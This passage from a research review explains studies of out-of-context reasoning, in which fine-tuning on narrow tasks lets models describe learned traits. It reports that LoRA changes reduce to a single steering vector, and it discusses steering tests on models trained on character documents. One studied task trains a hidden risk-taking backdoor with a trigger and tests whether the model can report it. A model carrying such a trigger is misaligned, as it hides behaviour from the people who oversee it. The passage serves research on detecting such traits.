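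*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports a similar problem in Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning on data without written reasoning. On chemistry questions, two of the fine-tuning methods it compares appear to have left the model with no usable thinking, while two others preserved it in more than 80% of answers. The versions without thinking scored higher (52% and 54%, against 43% and 45%), so accuracy alone would not have revealed the loss.

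For a description such as Pangolin's, thinking should help for the same reason it helps on two-hop questions. The model could write that it is Pangolin and that Pangolin speaks German, and then answer in German. Berglund and colleagues included sample replies with this kind of reasoning in training. Their test prompts mostly avoided it, and a check of ten replies per task found no model reciting its description first. Prompts meant to encourage the recitation gave no significant advantage, but these were GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 models with no reasoning training.

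### Reproducing the effect with one vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what narrow fine-tuning changes inside Gemma 3 12B. They used four tasks from earlier studies:

- In the risk task, the model learns to choose the riskier (or safer) of two options, and the test is whether it then describes itself as risk-taking (or cautious).
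- In the city task, it learns distances from an unnamed "City 12345" to other places and has to name the city.
- In the function task, it learns the outputs of a function with a meaningless name and has to describe the function.
- In the backdoor task, it learns to take risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt, and has to report that it has such a trigger.

The team fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Leaving out a scaling factor, a layer with original weights W and input x then produces

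output = Wx + BAx

where A and B are the small trained matrices. The added part, BAx, could in principle differ for every input. The team compared it at 40 positions, half of them in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In almost every pair, the additions pointed along the same line, with a cosine similarity close to 1 in absolute value. The fine-tuning had in effect learned to add one fixed direction:

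output ≈ Wx + v

A vector v added to a model's activations in this way is called a steering vector. If the fixed direction explains the learned behaviour, adding it without the rest of the LoRA should reproduce the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues tested this, vectors extracted from the trained LoRA worked on the function task, but less reliably than the LoRA itself. Vectors they trained from scratch did as well as LoRA or better on the risk, city and function tasks.

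For cities and functions, the team added the vector only where the code name appeared, so it changed what the name stands for rather than the whole model. On the backdoor task, the model learned to take risks when the trigger appeared, whether trained with LoRA or a steering vector. But it couldn't report the trigger with either method, and it scored lower than the original model when tested on this. The steering vector therefore generalized wherever LoRA did, but the backdoor task can't show whether some generalization needs more than a vector, because neither method generalized there.

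The team hypothesizes that the model already represents concepts such as caution and uses them in many ways, so fine-tuning only has to push its activations towards the right one. Some evidence supports this. When they translated the direction learned in the safe version of the risk task into words, the closest ones included "cautious" and "lowering". The function task results fit the hypothesis less well. Training runs that differed only in their random starting point produced quite different vectors, and none closely resembled the difference between the model's activations for the code name and for the real function.

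If the hypothesis is right, the checkpoint's earlier training matters a great deal, because a single vector can't carry much content. It can call up caution or Tokyo only in a model that has already learned what they are, probably mostly in pre-training. Instruction tuning might still help a model describe itself as cautious, because the model has to connect the concept with the character that says "I", and a base model has no fixed character of that kind. Wang and colleagues studied one model, so their results don't show whether the same vector would work in its base version.

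Their tasks also go from examples to a description, the reverse of the chatbot test. Hahm and colleagues tried steering a Qwen3.5-9B trained on documents describing the characters. They computed a vector for one of a character's behaviours, such as loving owls, and added it to the model. The character's other behaviour then appeared in up to 60% of answers for Acaciawl, 70% for Ducky and 90% for the third character, an alien who wants to conquer humanity with quantum computers. It never appeared when they steered Qwen3.5-9B towards the same behaviours without that training. The effect largely remained after they removed the part of each vector that pointed towards the second behaviour.

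The percentages are the best results over many layers and strengths, and the effect appeared only within a limited range of them, so a typical push would have a smaller effect. Still, pushing towards owls led to acacias only in the model that had read about Acaciawl, not in the original model, so the effect of the push depended on what the model had already learned. Hahm and colleagues varied the documents but kept the starting checkpoint fixed. Repeating the experiment on both Qwen3.5-9B and its base version, with the same documents, would measure what the post-training contributes.
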